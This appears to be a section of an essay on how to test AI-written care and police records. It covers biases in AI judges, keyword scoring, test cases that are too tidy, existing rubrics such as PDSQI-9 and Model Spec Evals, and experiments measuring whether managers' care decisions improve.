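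A scorer's biases matter most when they favour one version of the prompt. Notes for a file will probably be longer than private drafts, and AI judges can be sensitive to length. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of a text's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between families of models, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another.

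AI judges may also penalize the hedges that a good record needs. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were right. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of one set of correct answers before the change and 47.8% after. The acceptance rate of the larger Llama 3 70B fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges showed no such bias. Newer models may do better, but an operator can easily repeat the test by adding "maybe" to notes that should have it.

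Adding more AI judges does not necessarily make a test more reliable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies, but it also cites evidence that panels of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias. When Croxford and colleagues had several models discuss a summary, the group agreed with physicians less than o3-mini did alone (0.768), partly because the models settled on high scores too quickly.

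A better safeguard is to have people score a random sample from each version of the prompt and compare their results with the scorer's, one version at a time. Suppose the draft and record versions each contain 50 errors, and the scorer finds 45 in one and 35 in the other. The comparison would show that the scorer missed more errors in one version, creating a false difference between them. Knowing only that it found 80% of the errors overall would not reveal this.

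Word lists cost less to run than AI judges but are worse at testing how an assistant handles records. Nayan and colleagues tested 140 combinations of model and prompt for framing effects. They found 21 significant effects when an AI judge scored the replies, but only one when they searched for keywords. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges from a list that includes "maybe", "could" and "appear", even inside quotations, which were rare in the texts it studied. In a care note, this method would attribute Mr Hale's own "maybe" to the model. It would also count the "could" in "He could not reach the phone" as a hedge, much as the Irvine word list counted "control" as stigmatizing in a note about blood pressure.

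### Cases that are too tidy

Invented cases are useful because the team knows exactly what happened, but they tend to be clearer than real visits. Draper and colleagues found no errors in the typical note from their headache consultation, where the clinician gave a clear diagnosis and plan, but five in the typical note from their rash consultation, where the diagnosis was uncertain. A test made up of cases like the headache would make almost any product look safe.

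Real recordings can also be too tidy if the team picks only the complete ones. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* used calls with complete clinical information, and its limitations section lists this as a source of sampling bias. For care notes, incomplete visits are the most informative because they show whether the model leaves missing information blank or fills it in.

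A good set of test cases should include interruptions, people who contradict themselves, and questions that nobody asked. It should include answers like the one that one of Draper and colleagues' actors gave, "no, no, no, no, yes". The set should also cover each type of document separately, because error rates in the Carnegie Mellon tests that FAS describes varied by type of police report as well as by product.

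### What existing methods leave out

PDSQI-9 is the closest existing method for scoring the text itself. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes its nine items, which cover qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness, citations and stigmatizing language. Seven physicians used it to score summaries of real patients' notes, and the reliability of their combined scores was high (0.867).

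Individual physicians agreed less. On a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.765 for citations and 0.394 for accuracy. They all gave the same answer about stigmatizing language for 87% of the summaries but only 61% of the original notes. Croxford and colleagues left stigmatizing language out of their item-by-item comparison of the AI's scores with the physicians' because it has a yes-or-no answer. Their results are therefore a poor reason to trust an AI judge on the wording that could hurt Mr Hale most.

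The form also leaves out some of what matters in a care file. Its citation item covers whether a summary points to the right earlier note, but not whether the claim in that note came from the patient or a neighbour. No item covers whether hedges match the evidence. An operator could keep the items on accuracy and thoroughness and add the measures for sources and hedges.

OpenAI's Model Spec Evals test more broadly how well models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 points in that document, an average of fewer than three per point. Each prompt has a short rubric. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87%.

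Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or how often such requests occur. The prompts are also mostly simple, everyday requests. For records, the main limitation is that each prompt gets a separate pass or fail, so a model could pass every time without anyone learning whether it would describe Mr Hale differently in a file and in private notes.

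OpenAI checked its rubrics by writing sample replies, having people label them as compliant or not, and investigating whenever the rubric's result differed from their labels. An operator could usefully do the same with sample notes about Mr Hale, including one whose only fault is a missing "maybe".

According to FAS, the police in Boulder tried a monthly audit that compared AI-generated reports with video footage. Such an audit can catch invented threats, but it requires a recording, which many home visits don't have. FAS wants the US Department of Justice to develop a standard way of measuring the accuracy and completeness of AI report-writing products and to publish the results for each one.

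### Do the decisions get better?

The strongest test is to give the finished records to people who use such records to make decisions, and measure whether they decide more accurately. This requires cases with a known right answer. For example, an actor could play Mr Hale from a script in which he fell twice on a loose carpet and drinks only on Sundays. A panel of experienced assessors would read the full script and agree on how many hours of home care he needs.

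Managers who know nothing about the script would then get one version of the note, chosen at random, and set the hours. No manager should see two versions of the same case. Another group should get the full transcript, to show the most that managers could have learned from the visit.

The measure has to be accuracy and not generosity. Suppose Mr Hale needs six hours a week and another client, Mrs Orr, needs two.

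| Notes the managers read | Hours for Mr Hale | Hours for Mrs Orr | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-draft version | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Version that makes everyone sound frail | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Record version | 5 | 3 | 1 |

With the second set of notes, Mr Hale gets the right amount of care, but only because everyone gets more. The record version costs no more than the private-draft version and halves the error, because it helps the managers tell the two clients apart.

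The managers should also be able to ask questions, with someone answering from the script. Writing "The worker did not ask how he fell" may prompt a manager to call and ask about the fall, and an experiment that allowed no questions would miss this benefit.

Testing with real managers would be expensive, but students or another model may be poor substitutes. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which US federal judges were more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant, although sympathy had no legal relevance to the case. Law students were less influenced by sympathy and followed precedent more closely, and GPT-4o behaved more like the students. If managers resemble the judges, a test on students or models could find that a label such as "difficult" makes no difference when it would lead a manager to give Mr Hale fewer care hours.

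Evidence from real decisions is harder to interpret. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* cites research in which patients with better discharge letters had fewer complications after leaving hospital. The letters may have helped, but well-run hospitals may also write better letters and provide better care.

A council could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning each visit to one of two prompts that both did well in the earlier tests. Some weeks later, an assessor who hadn't read the files would visit a sample of the clients and judge how much care each needed. The council could then see which prompt had led its managers closer to the assessor's judgements.
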